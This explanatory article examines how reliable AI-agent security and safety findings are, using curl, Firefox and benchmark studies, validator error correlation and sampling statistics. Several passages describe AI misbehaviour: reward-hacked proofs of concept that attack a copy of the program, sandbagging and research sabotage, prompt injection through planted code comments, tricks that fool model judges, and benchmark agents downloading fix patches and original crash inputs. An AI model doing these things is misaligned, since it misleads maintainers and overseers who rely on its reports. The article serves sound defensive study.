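# How Far to Trust Security and Safety Findings Produced by AI Agents

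## What AI agents report, and how a report can be wrong

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running code and using other software. Companies and researchers now use agents to work on computer security and AI safety. The agents search source code for flaws, attack other models to see where they misbehave, run and score tests, and carry out experiments. A finding is an agent's claim that some software or model has a particular flaw or property, together with any accompanying evidence, and it is only a candidate until someone checks it.

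AI agents now produce candidate findings faster than people can check them. In the year to 2 November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gathered 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its disclosure dashboard that human review limits the rate of the whole process. Anyone who receives a finding therefore has to decide how far to believe it and what kind of check would show if it is wrong.

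### Four kinds of finding

A vulnerability report is a claim that an attacker could exploit a flaw in software. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on a machine uploading a file with curl, a data-transfer tool with around thirty billion installations.

A red-team finding about a model comes from deliberately attacking the model to expose its weaknesses. For example, the finding might be that a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock but will explain it when the request is part of a play.

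An evaluation score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. Before searching for new flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce old ones, and the model reproduced a high percentage of them.

Alignment research is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The result of an experiment might be that a new training method halves how often a model deceives its users.

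### One vulnerability, from candidate to CVE

The curl flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that the program frees a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it and later uses that pointer. A server could interrupt an upload so that curl failed to clear one pointer, and data from the server could then land in the memory it pointed to. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with the company's OSS Scanner. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, presumes that the tool runs on Anthropic's AI models.

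A flaw like this starts as a candidate, as the Firefox work shows. Twenty minutes into its search, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine. One Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and then two colleagues did too. By the time the researchers filed the report, with a proposed patch, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

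The next item is a reproducer, also called a proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers the flaw when run. Tong's report to curl included one with everything needed to run it. Stenberg asks all reporters for a reproducer because otherwise the maintainers (the people responsible for the project) have to build one themselves.

The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it is real, how severe it is and what to do with it. Curl's security team received Tong's report on 15 September and confirmed it within hours. They rated it HIGH rather than CRITICAL because an attack would require a victim to upload a file of roughly the right size to a malicious server, and would depend on a pattern of memory use that varies between Linux distributions. They judged that an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

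The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to release the fix sooner. About a week before the release, Stenberg (2026) announced the flaw's severity and its number, CVE-2026-92392, but no details. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and curl is authorized to issue its own. Linux distributors and paying customers were to receive more information before the release. The new version, released on 14 October, fixed the flaw and twenty-one less severe vulnerabilities.

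This timing follows a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix, and the details become public with the fix or when a deadline passes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days for anything reported in 2026. The deadline for reports from January 2027 will be 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity and 45 days for others. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, but it requires a security engineer to review every flaw that an automated system finds.

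AI is also weakening the custom. The security firm Calif, working with Claude, found a flaw in the web server nginx, and the fix became public on 24 March 2026. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, an AI-powered tool that watches code changes used the fix to produce a working crash that same day. Schneier (2026) warned in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a rumour of a flaw can be enough for an agent to find it. The curl project, swamped with reports, has handled everything below HIGH severity publicly since 26 October.

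Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by 2 November. It sent 3,225 of them directly, without the outside firms' check, and some maintainers had asked for this. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087.

### Counting right and wrong findings

Suppose an agent examines 1,000 functions in a program, and 20 of them really contain a flaw. The numbers are invented.

| | Flaw present | No flaw | Total |
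|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a flaw | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Agent reports nothing | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 25 reports of flaws that do not exist are false positives. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of existing flaws that the agent finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The base rate is the share of true cases among all the cases being checked. It is 2% for the agent checking the functions, and a base rate that low reduces precision even when the agent seldom errs. The precision of one stage becomes the base rate of the next, so the base rate is 37.5% for a second program or a person who checks only the 40 reports.

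A team that checks all 40 reports learns only the top row of the table. It can count the 5 missed flaws only by finding them some other way, so recall on real software is usually unknown. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's code with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first held back as too dangerous for general release. The report curl received on 6 May listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. On 20 May Joshua Rogers of the security company Aisle reported a use-after-free that, according to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), had been in the code since version 7.88.0. In October curl published two more old memory errors, one of them credited to "Luna with Claude". The scan's report was accurate about what the scan had found, but it was poor evidence of which flaws the code contained.

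Testers can measure recall if they already know which flaws the code contains. PentesterLab (2026) describes a trial in which Eddie Zhang tested several tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. One autonomous agent missed it after almost twelve hours. Frontier models found it on some attempts and missed it on others, while a smaller local model, made to go through the code file by file, found it every time. One flaw is too little evidence to judge recall in general, but the results suggest that how an agent covers the code can matter as much as which model it uses. Published flaws are easier to obtain but make a worse test, because a model may have seen them in training. Anthropic could not tell how far to trust Claude's score on the old Firefox flaws for this reason.

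### The ways a finding fails

The simplest failure is an honest error, where the agent misreads the code or reasons badly and makes a false claim. Two of the researchers working on the nginx flaw asked Claude the same question in separate sessions. Claude told one that the attack they had in mind was impossible, but produced a working version for the other on the first try. A later draft written with Claude included the claim that this attack "never crashes" the server. When the researchers had Claude test all sixteen possible memory alignments, the server crashed with two of them.

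Other findings describe the code correctly but are not vulnerabilities. Whether a bug counts as one depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and uses it defends against. For example, CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other cloud software, does not consider it a vulnerability if a program that only an administrator can run lets that administrator take privileged actions. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation, does not count the failure of an extra layer of protection as a vulnerability on its own. Kernel developers wrote in *Documentation*, a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list, that most of the bugs their security team receives are ordinary bugs mislabeled as security bugs.

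The Mythos scan of curl ran into the same problem. It produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one, called another "just a bug", and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. Stenberg counts those three as false positives. Anthropic might well not, since its "true positive rate" includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model and bugs that had already been reported. The outside firms, using that definition, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. When Stenberg and colleagues later reviewed 45 findings from the OSS Scanner, they accepted five (11.1%) as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be plain bugs, three not to be bugs at all, and one to be completely wrong. The batches differ, and curl was tightening its standards at the time, but a good part of the gap between 94.2% and 11.1% comes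 from the definitions, so a precision figure is close to useless without its definition.

Errors in severity are harder to notice. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own public ledger. People also disagree with each other about severity. Curl's maintainers rate the use-after-free that Rogers reported as Low, because it needs an option that hardly anyone uses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw as Critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10.

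A duplicate report is correct but still takes up someone's time, because they have to read it before recognising it. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) recounts that AISLE reported one OpenSSL flaw 33 days before another researcher did. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic (2026) lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings repeated its own earlier ones. The Linux kernel project now expects duplicates, and its guidance, as described in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*, is that people should usually discuss AI-found bugs in public, since several people may find the same bug at once.

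Reward hacking is a different sort of failure, in which an agent raises its score by a shortcut that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. If the score depends on having a proof of concept that runs, an agent can do well with one that runs but proves nothing. CNCF's maintainers have seen proofs of concept like this, in which a model writes code that resembles the application and attacks that copy instead of the real program. They do not say whether the model was confused or taking a shortcut, and it would be hard to tell from the report alone. Running the attack against the real program exposes the failure in either case.

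An agent can also fail deliberately, through sandbagging or research sabotage. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, as when an agent recognises a hidden back door but leaves it out of its report, so the maintainer has no finding to check. Research sabotage is steering research to a wrong or useless result, for instance by choosing a weak comparison so that a poor safety method looks good. Rerunning that experiment would give the same misleading result because the flaw is in its design.

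A report can also be wrong because an attacker has deceived the agent. An agent that audits code reads the comments in it, so an attacker can plant one claiming that a file has already passed review and needs no further attention. This is called prompt injection. An agent that follows the planted text may miss a flaw or invent one without intending to deceive anyone.

### What evidence each kind of finding can carry

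A crash is about the best evidence an agent can supply, because anyone with the input and the right version of the software can reproduce it, however careless or dishonest the agent was. Firefox's developers told Anthropic that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches had helped them trust its reports. But a crash proves only that the program crashes, not that the bug is a security risk. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, and these led to 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Axios that Claude had also found dozens of bugs with no direct security risk (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

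When a flaw does not crash anything, the reporter has to argue what the program should have done. Curl used to accept a website's certificate for an oddly written address that the certificate did not cover. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE, because an attack needed such unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which adjudicates such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. Both sides accepted that the bug was real, so a reproducer could not have settled whether it deserved a CVE.

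A red-team finding can include the exact prompt and the model's answer. But a model's answers vary, so a prompt that worked once may fail nine times in ten. The useful evidence is the success rate over many attempts on a named version of the model, along with the rule for what counted as a success. An evaluation score should come with the tasks, the raw answers, the grading code and some assurance that the model had not seen the answers in training. Anthropic moved from old Firefox flaws to unknown ones for this last reason.

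An alignment experiment can come with its code and data, and other researchers can repeat it on a held-out test, meaning data withheld from the original researcher until the work is finished. This checks the reported number, but inferring from it how a model will behave elsewhere still requires judgement, and human judgement is unreliable on some questions.

The claim that a model is safe is the hardest to support, because it covers everything the model might do. A single test run can refute the claim by turning up one bad answer, but it can't confirm it. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand conversations will pass a one-conversation test 999 times out of 1,000. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the agent running the test might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

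## What probability says about checking many findings

A validator is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects candidate findings. When an agent produces thousands of candidates, people can't recheck every decision, but they can estimate how many accepted findings will be wrong if they know how often the validator errs and how many candidates were real.

### Precision after one check

The calculation needs the base rate, b, and two numbers that describe the validator. Its sensitivity, s, is its recall on the candidates it checks, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of false candidates that it accepts. Of all the candidates, a fraction b × s is then real and accepted, and a fraction (1 − b) × f is false and accepted, which gives:

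precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 candidate findings, of which 10% are real, and a validator accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The validator accepts 900 of the 1,000 real candidates and 900 of the 9,000 false ones, so precision is 50%. Half of the accepted findings are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%, because false candidates outnumbered real ones nine to one before validation.

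The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The candidates start at one real to nine false, and the validator multiplies those odds by s/f, which is nine, to give one to one, or 50% precision. A validator that accepted every real candidate would raise precision only to 53%. Reaching 90% with a single validator of the same sensitivity would require cutting its false-positive rate from 10% to about 1.1%.

Measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers, cites a language model that wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With those rates, precision in the example would be about 22%. The review also cites a specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That would raise precision to 77% but reject nearly 400 of the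 1,000 real flaws. Error rates may differ between mathematics answers and vulnerability reports, so anyone using a validator on software needs to measure its error rates on software.

### Adding a second validator

Suppose a second validator, B, of the same quality as the one in the example, A, checks whatever A accepts. If their errors are independent, B accepts 10% of A's 900 false acceptances and 90% of its 900 real ones, which raises precision from 50% to 90%. If B instead repeats 60% of A's false acceptances and still accepts 90% of the real ones, precision rises only to 60%.

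| | Real candidates left | False candidates left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| After A | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| After A and B, independent errors | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| After A and B, B repeats 60% of A's false acceptances | 810 | 540 | 60% |

Testing B on its own would not reveal the problem. B could accept 540 of the 900 false candidates that A accepted and 360 of the 8,100 that A rejected, and its overall false-positive rate would still be 10%. Finding the overlap requires running both validators on the same candidates and knowing the right answers.

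Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If A and B have false-positive rates p and q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on false claims, then

share of false claims that both accept = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, the formula gives 1% + ρ × 9%, so an overlap of 6% (540 of 9,000) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

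### How often language models share errors

The best-known evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

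This 60% is unrelated to the 60% in the table. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two validators that are both wrong always agree. For validators, the relevant rate is how often B errs when A has erred, but Kim and colleagues start from questions that both models got wrong. Their result suggests that the same things mislead different models, which would make joint errors more common on yes-or-no questions too, but we can't use it to estimate how much more common.

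*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure, CAPA, that carries over better. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will give the same yes-or-no answer 82% of the time, mostly because both are right. CAPA subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the most that could remain, which is 1 minus the chance agreement. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Across 130 models, again on multiple-choice tests, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

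They also had nine models give yes-or-no verdicts on whether other models' written answers were right, without seeing the answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The experiment doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, but it is a reason to worry about a validator that resembles the agent it is checking. The worry is greatest when they are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that all six models it tested on questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

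Gorbett and colleagues measured the yes-or-no case directly by asking 15 open-weight models whether fixed claims were true. After they adjusted for the models' habit of answering yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of this and correlation for the other 4.0. The average correlation was 0.25, well below the 0.56 in the example. Using 0.25 in the example leaves about 290 false candidates after both checks and gives a precision of 73%, which is better than 60% but still far below 90%.

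Choosing B from a different model family helped little. This comparison used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. A more accurate validator may help more than a different one. These models gave one-word answers with their reasoning switched off, so the error rates probably don't carry over to a current agent that can work on a report for an hour.

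The same study describes a partial check for shared errors that needs no answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only that 2% to 11% were. It misses any error that both models make consistently.

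Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because some items are ambiguous and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. But the panel was also equivalent to only two votes on a two-way choice with fixed answers.

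With three or more validators, pairwise correlations don't determine how many false findings get past all of them. If three validators each accept 10 of 100 false candidates and each pair shares two, then two candidates get past all three when every pair shares the same two, and none do when each pair shares a different two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems out of 330, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The paper also tested models on 79 science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on ten of the questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore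 hide shared failures that appear in open-ended work.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence, from a task closer to checking an agent's report. Models judged whether a long research report or a record of a coding agent's work met a given requirement, and human annotators supplied the right answers. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Based on the models' accuracy scores, independent errors would have overlapped by about 7% and 13%, or less, depending on how one counts. The models therefore shared more errors than chance would predict, but most of their mistakes were different, so a second frontier model could catch many of them. Asking the same model again is less useful. A majority of three to five votes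 from one model captured most of the gain from repeated voting, because more votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

None of these studies measured how often two models accept the same false vulnerability report, but it does happen. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed an OpenSSL flaw that did not exist, and a single test of the software refuted it. Such a test is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on reading the code correctly, so it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the reviewers.

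### What a random sample can establish

People can also check a random sample of the accepted findings by hand. If a share e of the findings is wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones contain no errors is (1 − e)^300, which is 4.9% when e is 1%. A team that finds no errors in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty.

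If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, almost regardless of the batch size. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks. If 300 checks find three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, if people checking findings notice only half of the errors, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at 2% instead of 1%.

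A sample of accepted findings also gives no information about the real flaws that the validator rejected. In the worked example, A rejects 8,200 candidates, of which 100 are real. A random sample of 300 rejections would contain three or four of them, enough to show that A is rejecting real flaws. Neither sample would include flaws that the agent never reported.

All of this depends on choosing the sample at random. Suppose a batch has 2,000 severe findings, of which 1% are wrong, and 8,000 others, of which 20% are wrong. A team that checks only severe findings will see an error rate of about 1%, while the rate for the whole batch is about 16%. Checking a larger number of severe findings won't fix this. Such a sample could instead overstate the batch's error rate if agents tend to exaggerate when they claim high severity. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of Anthropic's candidate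 findings and gave priority to the severe ones, so the 94.2% confirmation rate need not hold for the rest. Voluntary reports have a similar problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using them to estimate how common a side effect is. A team that cares most about severe findings can draw a separate random sample at each severity level and weight the results by the number of findings at that level.

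The limit on the error rate still holds against an adversary if people choose the sample at random after the agent has finished and the checkers would recognise an error. But a low error rate may not mean low risk when an adversary chooses where the errors go. One false assurance that a login system has no back door could do more damage than a hundred random mistakes. A random check of 300 findings out of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including one planted error, and a 26% chance of including at least one of ten. The sample gives no protection if the agent can predict which findings people will check, or can write a false finding that the checkers will believe. A clean sample from one batch also doesn't guarantee that the next batch is sound if the agent can change its behaviour in between.

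Adversaries can also change the validator's error rates, which the precision formula treats as fixed. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, submitted in place of an answer, fooled model judges. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these non-answers, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. An agent trained to satisfy a validator could learn such tricks without intending to deceive. If A in the worked example accepted 80.6% of false candidates and still accepted 90% of real ones, it would raise precision only from 10% to 11%.

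## Controlled tests of agents that find and filter software flaws

The formula for precision requires error rates, which for vulnerability reports must come from software with known flaws or from reports that people have checked by hand. Researchers have now measured error rates for agents that search code and agents that filter the output of other tools. They have also tested the graders that decide whether an agent succeeded, because grading errors make the agent's score less reliable.

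### Known flaws and live projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven tools in two ways. It measured recall by running the tools on old versions of C, C++ and Java projects with 265 known flaws of eight types, including memory leaks and command injection. It then measured the false discovery rate, the share of reports that were false, by running the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, such as sections of the Linux kernel.

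Two of the tools are general coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five are specialised detectors that use a language model for fixed steps in a larger program. The other four, including the widely used CodeQL, are conventional static analysers, which examine code without running it and report whatever matches their rules.

| | Known flaws found, of 265 | Reports on live projects | False reports | Average per live project |
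|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 (62%) | 44 | 9 (20%) | $5.38, 15 minutes |
| Claude Code | 192 (72%) | 131 | 103 (79%) | $9.67, 13 minutes |
| CodeQL | 37 (14%) | 6,874 | 704 of 829 sampled (85%) | 21 minutes |

Claude Code found more of the known flaws than Codex, so it would rank higher on recall alone, but it did worse on live projects. There it made 28 correct reports, compared with 35 from Codex, and eleven times as many false reports as Codex. Its reports on live projects were nearly as unreliable as CodeQL's.

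Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to effort. Codex made 32 tool calls per report and Claude Code made 21, and Claude Code often reported suspicious code before confirming that the dangerous path was possible. But the two agents also used different models, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it. Each agent ran only once, and both models have since been superseded.

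The program that runs the model clearly affects how many flaws are found. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit, one of the specialised detectors, found two of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model. The specialised detectors had false discovery rates between 79% and 100% on live projects.

Codex also labelled the reports as true or false, including its own. That would normally be a reason to distrust its 20%, but the researchers checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five true and five false reports for each tool on each project. Codex never had more than five of either on a project, so the sample could include all 44 of its reports.

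Codex's precision was 46% on the old versions, compared with 80% on the live projects. The definition of a false report may explain much of the difference. On the old versions, Li and colleagues counted a report about a vulnerable file as false if it didn't match the recorded flaw, even though it might describe another real flaw.

Running the agents cost about $3.70 per real flaw for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code (total cost divided by correct reports). People's time is the larger expense. The researchers spent more than 150 person-hours examining 355 reports and working out what had gone wrong in them, or about 25 minutes per report. At that pace, checking the reports would take about half an hour per real flaw for Codex and two hours for Claude Code.

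### Why the detectors err

Li and colleagues sorted 5,896 false reports from all the tools by cause, again using Codex for most of the labelling. In 63% of them, the tool had flagged harmless code as dangerous. In another 15%, it had failed to follow the program from one function into the next, and in 9% it had missed a safety check or a clean-up step. Almost a third of the false reports came from a single configuration of one specialised detector, so these shares are weak evidence about agents. Claude Code's 103 false reports had more varied causes. Of these, 42% came from flagging harmless code, 19% from failing to follow the program between functions, 18% from missing a safety check or clean-up step, and 15% from describing a path that the program could never take.

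In one error, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux kernel function that could return early without freeing some memory, but the function's caller frees that memory when this happens. Another detector wrongly treated two versions of a function in the text editor Vim as if the program would call one after the other. The versions are for different operating systems, and no single build contains both.

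Conventional tools can repeat one such mistake thousands of times. CodeQL made 6,345 reports about gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them were about missing checks for an empty result from functions that, by the project's conventions, never return one.

The agents missed real flaws mostly because they didn't recognise a project's own functions or didn't examine every place that used them. Both agents missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they didn't identify the kernel-specific function that allocated the memory. When the researchers supplied the names of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. A maintainer could supply these names, but an outsider scanning hundreds of projects usually couldn't.

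### Agents that filter scanner alerts

An agent can also validate a conventional scanner's output, reading each alert and dismissing the false ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran the scanner CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects, and its ten noisiest rules alone produced 19,456 false alerts. They counted an alert as false if it didn't match the known vulnerability, so a few may have been real. They also cite earlier findings that more than 76% of scanner warnings can be irrelevant and that most developers want a false-positive rate below 15% to 20%.

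*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three agent programs, each with three models, as filters for scanner alerts. Its main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a flaw. Four conventional scanners together raised alerts on 98.3% of the safe programs. The best filter, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3% at about 15 cents per alert.

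The same filter also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real flaws (22%), so its sensitivity is 78%. Its false-positive rate is about 6%. On the benchmark, where half of the programs are flawed, about 93% of the alerts it accepts are real. If only one alert in ten were real, the same error rates would reduce that precision to about 57%.

The 22% also averages very different rates for different types of flaw. The filter dismissed 1% of SQL injection flaws, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and 2% of command injection flaws. But it dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, sometimes on the grounds that the alert described poor practice and not an exploitable flaw. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, but a team that automated the filter would still lose most of its warnings about weak cryptography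 and could not tell this from the filter's overall accuracy.

On 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, the agent program OpenHands, running GPT-5, dismissed 93% of the false alerts, the highest share in the test. It also wrongly dismissed 12 of the 18 real alerts it assessed. Running DeepSeek Chat instead, it dismissed no real alerts but only 39% of the false ones. The sample is small, and one person labelled nearly all of it.

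Letting a model explore the code didn't always help. On the benchmark, DeepSeek Chat did better with a single prompt than as an agent. Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe programs that it judged correctly from a single prompt but wrongly under SWE-agent. In these cases, the agent often stopped assessing the alert and started looking for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much.

The researchers' most impressive result comes from 50 alerts in five C and C++ projects. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 21 of the 22 false alerts and only one of the 28 accurate ones. With a single prompt, the same model dismissed only eight of the false alerts, even when given every file the agent had opened. The gain therefore came from working through the code in steps. But the result is weaker evidence about security flaws than it appears, because at least 12 of the 22 false alerts claimed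 only that a variable was never used, which an agent can refute by searching for the variable's name.

### Testing the graders

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can trigger 344 known flaws: 103 in Chrome's JavaScript engine (V8), 104 in Firefox's (SpiderMonkey) and 137 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the source code, the files to examine and the type of flaw, and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw.

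Codex solved 58% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 and 39% with GPT-5.4, so a figure for one model can be out of date by the next release. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 31%, but it ran out of time on 208 tasks. Each solved task cost about $19 with GPT-5.5 and $72 with Opus 4.6.

These scores depend on how one decides whether a crash came from the intended flaw. The simplest rule accepts any crash of the vulnerable version. A stricter and more common rule also requires the input to run cleanly on the patched version. Lee and colleagues instead had a language model decide, using a description of the target flaw and the output from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions. They compared all three methods with labels they settled by hand. Under those labels, the six agent setups had 464 successes in total.

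| Grader | Successes accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 581 | 117 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90% | 56% |
| Model judge | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The stricter rule distorted the rankings most. On V8, it credited GPT-5.5 with 18 successes and Opus 4.6 with 17, but the counts settled by hand were 49 and 23. The rule rejected valid work whenever the patched version stopped with a harmless error, failed for unrelated technical reasons, or still crashed on a closely related bug.

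All 17 of the model judge's errors were on Linux. When a browser engine crashes, its debugging tools usually report the exact file and line, so the judge can match the crash to the target. Kernel evidence is less clear, partly because the test has to start a whole operating system in a virtual machine, and a failed run leaves a gap in the evidence. The kernel's memory checker may also report a different but related type of error from the one expected. And the patched kernel may still crash close to the original flaw, either because the patch didn't cover every route to it or because there is a second bug nearby. The judge's false acceptances for GPT-5.5 were all cases where the patched kernel still crashed close to the original flaw.

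The 99.1% is good evidence that a model can match a crash to a flaw when it is told which flaw to look for. It does not measure the judge's precision on new vulnerability reports, which come without a known flaw to match. The hand labels may also make the judge look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used its verdicts to choose which cases to inspect. They inspected every success it accepted and all 132 rejected inputs that had caused a genuine crash. The other rejected inputs had never crashed the vulnerable version, so they were very unlikely to be valid.

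A grader can also accept an attack that works only under the wrong conditions. Lee and colleagues originally ran every Linux input with full administrator rights. They then took the successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger and reran them without those rights, and 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 failed. The crashes were real, but they didn't demonstrate the publicly recorded vulnerability. The final scores count only inputs that work with the appropriate rights.

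### Answers the agents may already have had

Tests on published flaws can also measure an agent's ability to look up the answer. In earlier runs of SEC-bench Pro, when agents had internet access, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks, compared with 106 in the final, offline runs. With GPT-5.4, its total fell from 105 to 72. The rules on user rights also changed, so the loss of internet access doesn't account for the whole drop. But the logs show that agents opened the commit that fixed a flaw, downloaded its patch and, in one case, retrieved the original input that triggered it. Checking the submitted input wouldn't reveal this, since a copied input works just as well as an original one.

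A model cut off from the internet can still use what it learned in training. Li and colleagues searched their agents' logs and found no explicit use of vulnerability records, but a model could remember a flaw without mentioning it. Most of their live projects were at versions newer than the models' training data, although much of the code in them may be older. Xiong and Zhang gave three models only the names of the OWASP programs and asked which were vulnerable. The models did no better than chance, so they probably hadn't memorised a list of answers, but they could still recognise the code itself.

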